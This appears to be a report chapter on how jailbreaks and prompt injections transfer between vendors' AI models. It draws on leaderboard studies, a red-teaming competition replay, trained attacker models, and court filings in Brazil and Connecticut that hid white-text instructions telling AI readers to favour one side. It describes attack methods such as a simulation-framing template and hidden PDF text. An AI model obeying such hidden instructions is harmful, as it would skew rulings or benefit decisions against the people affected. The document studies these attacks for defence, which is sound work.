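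The template has six components. On some of the models, with reasoning off, the researcher removed one component at a time and repeated the test. Removing the most important component lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another component was important on Gemini 3 Pro, and a third made no difference on any of the models tested this way. Removing a component also shortens the text, which may explain part of the effect.

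One text can therefore succeed on several vendors' models even if the models share no single flaw, because it can include a part that works on each. The benefits fraudster who puts a separate passage for each vendor's model into one letter would be relying on this. The joined suffixes of 2023 sometimes interfered with one another, but this template's components worked together on most of the models. Even if an office finds different weaknesses in its vendors' models, a single text may still beat them all.

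### Fifteen hundred attacks on four flagship models

A single template also gives a narrow view of each vendor. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that examines AI safeguards. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

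The team called an attack universal for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. To limit the cost, they ran an attack on the full set only if it had first succeeded on half of 8 requests and then on half of 24 others.

| Model, tested June–July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
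|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, gives the $14,000 as a statistical lower bound on the cost if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists at all.

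At least 116 of the tester's 500 attacks transferred between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in that they were universal on both, though not necessarily for the same field. This follows because the tester used the same 500 attacks on every model, and the counts of universal attacks on these two, 385 and 231, add up to 616. The tester had not adapted the attacks to either model. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success on both models in every field, while the effect of others varied by model and field.

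Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer to the template tried on 23 models, so an agency that tested it only with this template would have ranked it close to the newest Claude models, but it was the weakest of the four in FAR.AI's tests. A model can resist one well-known text because its developer has blocked that text or something similar, and still be vulnerable to hundreds of other combinations of the same public techniques.

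The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have limits. The automatic scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also checked, although an error of that size could not explain the gap between the models. More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adjusts to the target's replies, and a real attacker could use those.

### How long an expert needs

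The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does use adaptive attackers. Its specialists try to defeat each model's safeguards and record how long it takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Finding one on the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. By the time the report was published, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

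The time needed to jailbreak a model also differed widely between vendors. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) put it at roughly 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different providers. Within a single model, it ranged from about five hours for biological misuse to about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated their effort on a few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic.

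The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort and money each company puts into its safeguards. An agency that buys the two highest-scoring models therefore cannot assume that both are well defended.

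Figures from 2026 are similar for the better-defended products. The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with its fixed attacks, so the institute's success shows how much an attacker gains by adapting.

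OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Outsiders still found one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

### The covert tests by Congress's auditor

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as an attacker in covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, describes the results. Two platforms gave information for building and setting off a car bomb. The other two gave plans for attacking the electricity grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check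 that the plans were feasible.

Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing text or suspending an account, but GAO bypassed them all with common techniques. This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT models, because GAO needed one plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI required an attack to work on three quarters of the requests in a field.

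GAO's tests are good evidence that a persistent person could get past any of the four vendors' safeguards. They are not evidence of transfer, because GAO pursued different plans on different platforms and did not report any single prompt that defeated all four. They also can't be used to rank the vendors, because twelve hours is an upper limit that includes drawing up the plan, and GAO identifies the platforms in its results only as A to D.

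The tests are a warning for an office where any one model can approve a claim. They don't show whether requiring all four models to approve would protect an office, because GAO did not try to defeat all four with one file.

### Which vendors to combine

By mid-2026 the leading developers' safeguards differed far more than the reports of spring 2025 had suggested, so the choice of vendors matters more than their number. If an office had required approval from both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least 116 of the FAR.AI tester's 500 attacks would have been dangerous to both. Replacing either model with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have reduced the pair's universal jailbreaks to zero. Adding a third weak model would probably have done much less. If one approval had been enough, replacing one weak model would have achieved little because the other would have remained.

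The results cannot show how much protection a second strong vendor adds. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models, so it could not measure how much their failures overlap. An adaptive attacker might need several hours to break each model and more time to combine both attacks into one text, or might immediately find one text that works on both.

FAR.AI has turned its tests into a minimum standard, which it suggests governments could require when they buy AI systems. A model fails if readily available attacks reliably get dangerous help from it. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil offers Gemini and Grok alongside ChatGPT. In July 2026, such a requirement would have excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

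For a benefits office, such a standard is a useful minimum, but it covers weapons and cyberattacks. Even on those subjects, protection is uneven. The template tried on 23 models worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning at its lowest setting, on 26 of 29 cyber requests but only 35 of the other 150. SpaceXAI eliminated the universal jailbreaks for biology that FAR.AI's tester had found on Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as its predecessor in the other four fields. As with the suffixes of 2023, the vendors' ranking could be quite different for false claims, so an office would have to test for that itself.

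### Telling every vendor about one flaw

When a jailbreak works on several vendors' models, someone has to tell each vendor before they can all fix it. The CERT Coordination Center notified five companies of its two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. According to the notice, various vendors changed their services, but the only company statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called the matter a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protection.

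Reporting such a flaw directly to the developers is harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer definite ways to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude them from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a reporting programme is the wrong remedy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

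Confidentiality agreements are a further obstacle. Researchers must join a programme and sign such an agreement to report a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has signed may then warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no such agreement and expressly allows researchers to tell other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the matter, since both work with people who find jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, but they quote the programmes' terms directly.

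They propose an independent clearing house that would notify all affected developers at the same time and give them limited time to fix the flaw before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports of AI flaws to the Center's process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

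When vendors fix a flaw at different times, the effect on an office depends on its approval rule. If one model's approval is enough to pass a claim, a text that works on all the models remains usable until the last vendor has fixed the flaw. If every model must approve, the first vendor's fix stops that text, at least until someone rewrites it.

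## Replaying 2,679 successful injections on fifteen models

A model that resists jailbreaks well may not resist prompt injections as well, and prompt injections are what a benefits fraudster would use. The most detailed public evidence on how injections transfer comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that the security company Gray Swan has run several times since late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

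In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says that between 15% and 50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition worked on other models. The Arena's results also show which models the transferring attacks came from, and this matters a great deal.

### Attacks that the user does not notice

The competition had 41 scenarios. In each, a model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could take actions such as sending a message or running a command. The contestant controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to look for urgent emails, and the contestant writes a marketing email that sits in the same inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary for the user.

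The agent's final reply also had to give no sign of the manipulation. In 32 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and another model scored the reply for concealment. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model. Concealment matters in a benefits office too, because a caseworker may read only the model's summary of a claim. If the summary mentioned a strange sentence below the signature, the caseworker could stop the payment.

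Contestants successfully attacked every model, 8,648 times in all. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including trial runs that contestants never submitted for judging. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace on each model throughout the competition, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

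The model seems to have mattered more than the technique. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 techniques, such as claiming urgency or impersonating someone in authority, and success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3% across them. The kind of work also mattered, with Gemini 2.5 Pro failing 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer screen and 8.9% when it used other tools.

Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design and on the paper, and Anthropic's model performed best. But contestants saw only code names for the models, so they could not deliberately favour one company.

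### Where the attacks came from

After the competition, the researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed each attack once on the 13 models and on two that had not taken part, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without written reasoning. (Four of the fifteen cannot read images and received only 2,449 of the attacks.)

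The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These are averages, and the rates differ greatly between attacks from different sources. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
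|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81 | at least 50, when repeated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69 | over 10 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | over 10 on every model except Opus | 1–5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64 on the more vulnerable models | 0 |

An attack that had broken Opus was likely to work on almost any other model, while attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL rarely worked on Opus. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took part in the research, also concluded in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

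Some of this imbalance comes from the difference in the models' overall failure rates. Opus failed on 2.5% of the attacks and Qwen3 VL on 53%, so even if every attack that beat Opus had also beaten Qwen3 VL, only about 5% of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL could have beaten Opus. Transfer would look lopsided even if the two models failed independently, since 53% of the attacks that beat Opus would also beat Qwen3 VL, but only 2.5% of those that beat Qwen3 VL would also beat Opus.

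Comparing each figure with the target's average is more informative. The whole pool succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, but the attacks that had broken Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time. On Opus, the whole pool succeeded 2.5% of the time, while the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL had a rounded success rate of 0%, meaning at most one worked. Arithmetic alone doesn't explain either difference. Attacks seem to vary in general strength, as Angell and colleagues found for jailbreaks, and only the strongest succeed against a strong model.

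Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit something fundamental in how models learn to follow instructions, while less robust models are also vulnerable to simpler tricks that others have learned to resist. This is plausible, but the replay does not test it directly. An attack that breaks a stronger model also does not always break weaker ones. Between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had broken Opus failed on a weaker model, depending on the target.

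The researchers published 95 attacks that broke Qwen3 VL but did not transfer to any of the closed models. An office that required approval from both Qwen3 VL and any one of those closed models would have stopped all 95, at least on the single try each attack got. Requiring a second model can therefore help a great deal when the first is weak.

### Requiring approval from Opus and Gemini 3 Pro

Suppose an office requires both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to approve each claim, and fraudsters send it hostile claims that work as often as these 2,679 attacks. If the two models failed independently, the share of attacks that got past both would be

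2.5% × 16% = 0.4%

But an attack that has beaten Opus is more dangerous to Gemini 3 Pro than an average attack. The right second factor is Gemini's failure rate on the attacks that beat Opus. The matrix puts this at 44% or more, since 44% was the lowest rate for attacks from Opus on any other model. With that figure, the share is

2.5% × 44% = 1.1%

The next table converts these rates into numbers of attacks and adds the result at 81%, the highest transfer rate from Opus.

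| Arrangement | Attacks that get through, of 2,679 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 429 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 67 |
| Both must approve, independent failures | 11 |
| Both must approve, 44% transfer | 29 |
| Both must approve, 81% transfer | 54 |
| Either may approve, 44% transfer | 467 |

If 44% of the attacks that succeed against Opus also succeed against Gemini 3 Pro, an office that already uses Gemini 3 Pro and adds Opus stops 400 of the 429 attacks that used to get through. An office that already uses Opus and adds Gemini 3 Pro stops only 38 of 67. Both end up with the same two models and the same 29 successful attacks, but the first office improves more because Gemini 3 Pro alone let far more attacks through. If 81% transfer, adding Opus would still stop 375 attacks, while adding Gemini 3 Pro would stop 13.

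In the joint failure formula, the 1.1% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12, yet almost three times as many attacks get through as would if the models were independent. When one model rarely fails, even a weak correlation can account for most of the joint failures. An agency that looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that the models are nearly independent.

A majority rule would again let two weak models outvote a strong one. If Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL failed independently, they would outvote Opus on 27% of the attacks, although Opus alone would let through only 2.5%. If they tend to fail on the same attacks, as the matrix suggests vulnerable models do, the office would let through even more.

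### How far to trust the 1.1%

The 44% comes from only 44 attacks, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate between roughly 30% and 59%. The uncertainty is larger still because the attacks come from at most 17 of the 41 scenarios and some probably share an author. The 44% is also the lowest rate for any target, so the rate for Gemini 3 Pro itself may well be higher. The calculation also applies the 44% to all 67 attacks that succeeded against Opus in the replay, including some that contestants had originally made on other models.

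The 2.5% success rate against Opus depends on which attacks were in the pool. Every attack had already beaten at least one model, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an amateur's first attempt would work. Far more of the attacks had originally succeeded against weak models than against strong ones, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Opus. A pool with more attacks from Opus would have beaten Opus more often. The replay also retested each model on the attacks that had originally beaten it. At least half of the 44 from Opus worked on it again, so fewer than 1.8% of the attacks from other models worked on it.

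A fraudster who can test attacks on Opus will send only those that worked there, rather than the whole pool. At least half of the attacks that had broken Opus broke it again, and at least 44% also broke Gemini 3 Pro. If these two outcomes were independent, 22% of his claims would get past both models at the first attempt, which is twenty times the 1.1%. Finding such an attack takes work, since only one attempt in 200 succeeded on Opus during the competition, but he can then reuse it.

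The replay may exaggerate transfer because contestants moved between models. They could adapt an idea that worked on one model to the next, so some attacks in the pool were shaped by models other than their official source. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few people's favourite ideas had a large influence on the results. The transfer is still real, since a fraudster could practise on several models too.

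Chance has the opposite effect. Models do not always give the same answer to the same input, and many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally broken. Each attack got only one try per model, so the low rates on Opus are rates per attempt, and some attacks recorded as failures would have succeeded on a second try.

Contestants also had advantages that a fraudulent claimant would lack. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a claimant does not know what instructions the agency has given its model or what form its recommendation takes. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, and most of the models worked without written reasoning. Kimi K2 failed on 30% of the attacks with reasoning and 35% without it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat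 their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets a single message and cannot respond to what the agent does.

### One template on nine models

The researchers also looked for attacks with almost identical wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one contestant, and had succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Their shared template presents the conversation as a simulation and the attacker's instructions as the controls. The contestant made only small changes to adapt it to each scenario.

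The 63 attacks cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so the template did not necessarily work on all of them. Even so, a second vendor might add little work for an attacker, because a contestant with one good template only had to fill in the details of the next task.

Four other families each covered three to eight scenarios. Three of them also came from a single contestant each. The fourth, which had worked on nine models, came from nine people, probably because some contestants already knew the same published techniques. So an agency could face the same template from several fraudsters who have never been in contact.

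### The later rounds of 2026

Gray Swan has since held five more rounds, one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Published results from these rounds cover newer models but give success rates only by target model, so they cannot show whether attacks on the strongest models still transfer better than the rest.

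In July, Anthropic published results for 1,130 attacks from the first-quarter round, covering 28 new scenarios. A later Anthropic report added second-quarter attacks, bringing the total to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table gives the percent chance that an attacker using these attacks succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | First-quarter attacks | First- and second-quarter attacks |
|---|---|---|
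| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 9.2 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 | not given |

On the larger set, most models from other developers scored between 24% and 53%. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but one attacker in five would get an injection past it within 15 attempts. An agency that chose Sol for its resistance to jailbreaks would still know little about its resistance to injections.

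The later report leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly. Anthropic explains that such models usually do worse because contestants tailor their attacks to them. Every success against the remaining models is therefore a case of transfer, which was not true of the 2,679 replays. Contestants would presumably have succeeded more often if they had attacked these models directly. But Gray Swan had picked the attacks for their ability to transfer, so an ordinary collection would succeed less often.

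Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that its own models win, although Gray Swan, which ran the later tests, is a separate company. The conditions also differed, and other developers' models may have had extra safeguards. In the later test, a filter for requests about cyberattacks or biology could pass a Claude model's work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as in the public product. This happened in 23% of the runs for Fable 5.1, and the older model did no worse on these attacks.

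### Attacker models that write a new text for each case

These tests all replay fixed texts, but an attacker can also train a language model to write injections and then use it against models it was not trained on. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Climbing the Hill*, using a small open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it only against OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra, and rewarded it whenever an injection worked. They then used it to attack six other models without further training.

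The tests used AgentDyn, a collection of 560 cases in which an agent encounters an injected instruction while handling software projects, shopping or everyday errands. The attacker model wrote ten injections for each case. The table gives its success rate in percent.

| Target | Developer | Single attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (used in training) | OpenAI | 18.3 | 45.0 |
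| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 6.6 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, retrained to resist injections | Alibaba | 49.0 | 87.1 |

Before training, the same attacker model never succeeded on five of the six new targets, and on Muse Spark it succeeded in 0.2% of cases within ten attempts. It therefore learned something from OpenAI's models that also worked on models from five other developers. A standard injection with fixed wording failed every time on five of the targets and succeeded 3.6% of the time on the Qwen model. But that was a single well-known text, and the best fixed texts from the Arena succeed much more often.

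The ability to write attacks is what transfers here. An agency that has seen a fixed text once can search for the same words in other claims, but a trained attacker writes new words for every case, so blocking one injection gives little protection against the next. A vendor could still block the texts if it can work out what they have in common.

If every model must approve a claim, a trained attacker still has to write a single file that gets past all of them. Yin and colleagues did not report how often one text succeeded against two targets. For GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, that rate could be anywhere from zero to 6.6% per attempt, where 6.6% is the rate for Gemini alone. It would be 1.4% if successes against the two models were independent.

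Retrying helped the attacker only to a limited extent, because successes were concentrated in certain cases, while every attempt failed in others. If each attempt on Gemini 3.6 Flash had an independent 6.6% chance of success, about half the cases would have succeeded within ten attempts, but only 21.8% did. The type of task also made a large difference on some models. Yin and colleagues had trained the attacker only on the software tasks, and against GPT-6 Luna it succeeded within ten attempts in 80% of those but only 15% of the shopping tasks. On Gemini 3.6 Flash the gap was much smaller, at 26% and 20%.

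They also tested the attacker on a second collection of tasks, AgentDojo, where it succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra within ten attempts in 30% of all cases and 26% of banking cases. Neither collection includes benefit claims, but a fraudster could train an attacker on claims he made up.

### Attackers that outlast an upgrade

Gray Swan has a trained attacker called Shade, which developers pay to have run against their models. In the version Anthropic uses for programming tasks, Gray Swan trains the attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the newest ones. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 91% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5. Fixed texts from the Arena had succeeded against the same model less than 5% of the time within 15 attempts. The programming scenarios were different from the Arena's, and the attacker had trained on the same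 tasks used in the test, which Anthropic considers far more generous to the attacker than real conditions. The gap is still wide enough to show that a low success rate for fixed texts does not guarantee a low rate for a trained attacker.

The ranking also changed. On the first-quarter Arena attacks, Opus 5 was more resistant than Claude Sonnet 5, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. Against the stronger Shade attacker, Sonnet 5 did far better than Opus 5, with 19% of attempts succeeding. Part of the difference may come from the filter that can hand Opus 5's work to Opus 4.8, since Sonnet 5's work is not handed to another model in these tests. An office that chose its most resistant model from a test with fixed texts might have chosen the wrong one.

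The stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but only when the request was handed over to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter reacts to cybersecurity content, which is common in programming tasks and should be rare in benefit claims. An agency should still ask its vendor which model answers when a filter intervenes, because the panel may be weaker than the names in the contract suggest.

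Shade's results are less useful for comparing vendors. Reflection AI, which also had its model tested with Shade, warns that the attacker had trained against Claude models, so another developer's model may look better than it would against an attacker trained on that developer's models.

An attacker can also close that gap by training further on the new target. When Yin and colleagues trained their model further against Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3, which it described as more resistant to injections. Without additional training, the attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases on the new version, compared with 22.0% for the earlier attacker, which had trained only on OpenAI's models. Meta's upgrade therefore gave an office little protection against an attacker already trained on the previous version.

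## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and the United States

Contestants in Gray Swan's competition attacked invented inboxes and web pages, but in 2026 courts in Brazil and the United States found prompt injections in real filings. The injections were written in pale text, like the sentence below the benefit claimant's signature.

### The Brazilian cases

In 2025 a lawyer suing a bank in São Paulo on a client's behalf filed a petition with a paragraph in white type on a white page. The paragraph was an instruction to any AI agent to grant the client free legal aid and urgent relief, and to summon the bank. On 19 May 2026 a judge ordered the lawyer to explain the paragraph, as Tavares reported in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA* (2026). The São Paulo court says it found the text through supervised use of its own AI tools. The lawyer's firm replied that many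 people work on its petitions and that it was investigating where the paragraph came from.

The same sentence had appeared word for word two weeks before the judge's order in CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a warning to judges from an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts. The centre may have heard about the petition early, or lawyers may have been sharing the sentence. If lawyers were sharing it, other filings probably contain it too.

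On 12 May a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their client's claim, or about R$84,250. The claim was an ordinary one for overtime, severance and hazard pay. The petition contained an instruction in white capitals for any AI to contest it only superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other commands the AI received. Sagin quotes the judgment at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

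The lawyers rejected the fine and said publicly that they had meant to "protect the client from AI itself". The wording of the hidden text suggests that they had the opposing side's AI in mind, since a judge's tool would have no reason to contest a petition or challenge its documents, which is the defendant's job. The judge nevertheless held that the offence was complete as soon as they filed the document. The text had no effect because the defendant never responded to the claim, and the judge took the lack of harm into account in setting the fine at half the legal maximum. Brazilian law normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar association, but the judge ruled that sabotaging the justice system is not part of representing a client.

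On 29 May a judge in Ibirité, in Minas Gerais, fined a lawyer R$8,100 over an appeal against another bank. All 20 pages contained hidden instructions for the reader's chatbot to slant any summary in the plaintiff's favour. The bank's law firm found them and told the court.

The technology committee of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, discussed hidden commands the day after the Parauapebas judgment, according to its minutes, *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026). A week later the court opened an internal investigation into attempts by lawyers and law firms to defraud its systems. By August it was using its new AI machines to look for injections, according to STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026). In Rondônia, the bar association suspended a lawyer while it investigated hidden commands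 in a petition, Rondônia Dinâmica reported in *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

The first case at the Supreme Federal Court, which rules on the constitution, came in September. The court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal over a public-sector job. When online voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242, as Macia reported in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (2026). The lawyer had already admitted hiding the text. He said his client knew nothing about it and that he acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his point. Zanin says he does not use AI to analyse cases.

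The hidden text in that appeal was more than 400 words long. It argued for the lawyer's side and suggested how the court should rule. A filter that searches for commands could miss much of this text, because appeals normally contain arguments.

### The Connecticut case

The American case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, is in a Connecticut state court. On 24 July 2026 the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, filed a motion for a default ruling that the court had already refused him. The motion contained instructions in white 3-point type for any AI model to agree with it and to work towards reversing the refusal. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the file on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026).

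Spader warned the plaintiff and called a hearing. The plaintiff then hid jokes and a link to a cartoon in later filings. He said the original hidden text was an audit of the court's AI systems, but Spader did not believe him. The wording supports Spader's view, because an auditor checking whether a model had read the motion could have asked it to include a specific word in its reply, whereas the plaintiff told it to agree.

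On 6 August Spader withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. The plaintiff's case continues, but he must now file everything on paper. He can no longer hide instructions in white text, because it leaves no mark on paper. He told reporters that faint grey text could still survive printing and scanning, which is true, but a person could also see it.

According to passages of the order quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), the court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. Spader did use AI while preparing the decision. He had found no American precedent, so he relied partly on the Parauapebas judgment, which he translated with Google's Gemini. He also checked his authorities with AI features of the legal database Westlaw. The Brazilian judgment quotes the lawyers' hidden instruction, so Gemini presumably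 received it as part of the text to translate. An office that does not use AI to review incoming claims may still pass hostile text to a model during another task, such as translation.

Nobody knows how a model would have handled the Connecticut motion if the court had used one. Reporters uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden text, said it had noticed and ignored it. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the court had already refused the same request and ChatGPT might have ruled that way anyway. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that lawyers ran similar tests and found that some models quickly spotted the trick and others did not.

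### How white text reaches a model

A PDF usually stores text as characters, along with instructions for drawing them in a certain font, size, colour and position. A program that displays the page follows these instructions, so white text on a white background looks like blank space to the reader.

A program that prepares the PDF for a language model usually copies out the characters without drawing the page. This drops their colour and size, so nothing in the extracted text marks the white sentence as different from the visible ones. To see what the model receives, Sagin recommends copying everything in the PDF and pasting it into a plain text editor.

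Optical character recognition (OCR), used for scanned pages, identifies letters in a picture of the page, so it cannot read text that exactly matches the background colour. Sagin correctly distinguishes OCR from reading a file's stored text, whereas Harris Beach Murtha's alert treats the two as equally vulnerable. He adds that modern systems rarely use OCR alone when a file already contains stored text.

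None of these steps depends on who made the model. The people who wrote the hidden texts did not need to know the vendor either, since they addressed "an AI agent", "artificial intelligence" or "Chat". The courts of Mato Grosso have a tool called LexIA that can switch between Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and other models. The wide range of success rates in the Gray Swan replay suggests that switching may change whether the model follows the hidden instruction, but the instruction still reaches the model. According to Sagin, LexIA's public documentation describes no filter that separates visible from invisible text.

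Hiding an instruction makes the attack easy to detect. An office can render each page as an image, read the visible text from it, and compare that with the text extracted from the file. Any sentence found only in the extracted text needs an explanation. The check doesn't rely on the models' replies, so it works whichever model reads the file and whatever the hidden sentence asks for. It won't catch an instruction printed in normal type deep in a long attachment, or a false qualification that an applicant states in visible text.

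Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, recommends in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) that courts record the size, colour, contrast and position of text, and give the model only what a person could ordinarily read. Courts should keep the rest for investigators and note its discovery in the case file, so that both parties learn of it. The council prefers that a system separate from the AI tool do this work. It also advises courts to filter the tool's replies, but warns that this isn't enough, because a summary can look impartial even when hidden text has distorted it.

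### Who noticed the text

| Court | Who noticed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state court | Court staff using the court's AI tools | Judge demanded an explanation |
| Parauapebas labour court | The court's AI tool, the judge or both | Fine of about R$84,250 |
| Ibirité, Minas Gerais | The opposing side's law firm | Fine of R$8,100 |
| Connecticut Superior Court | The judge, from odd white space | Paper filing only |
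| Supreme Federal Court | The court's technology office | Two votes for a fine of R$3,242 |

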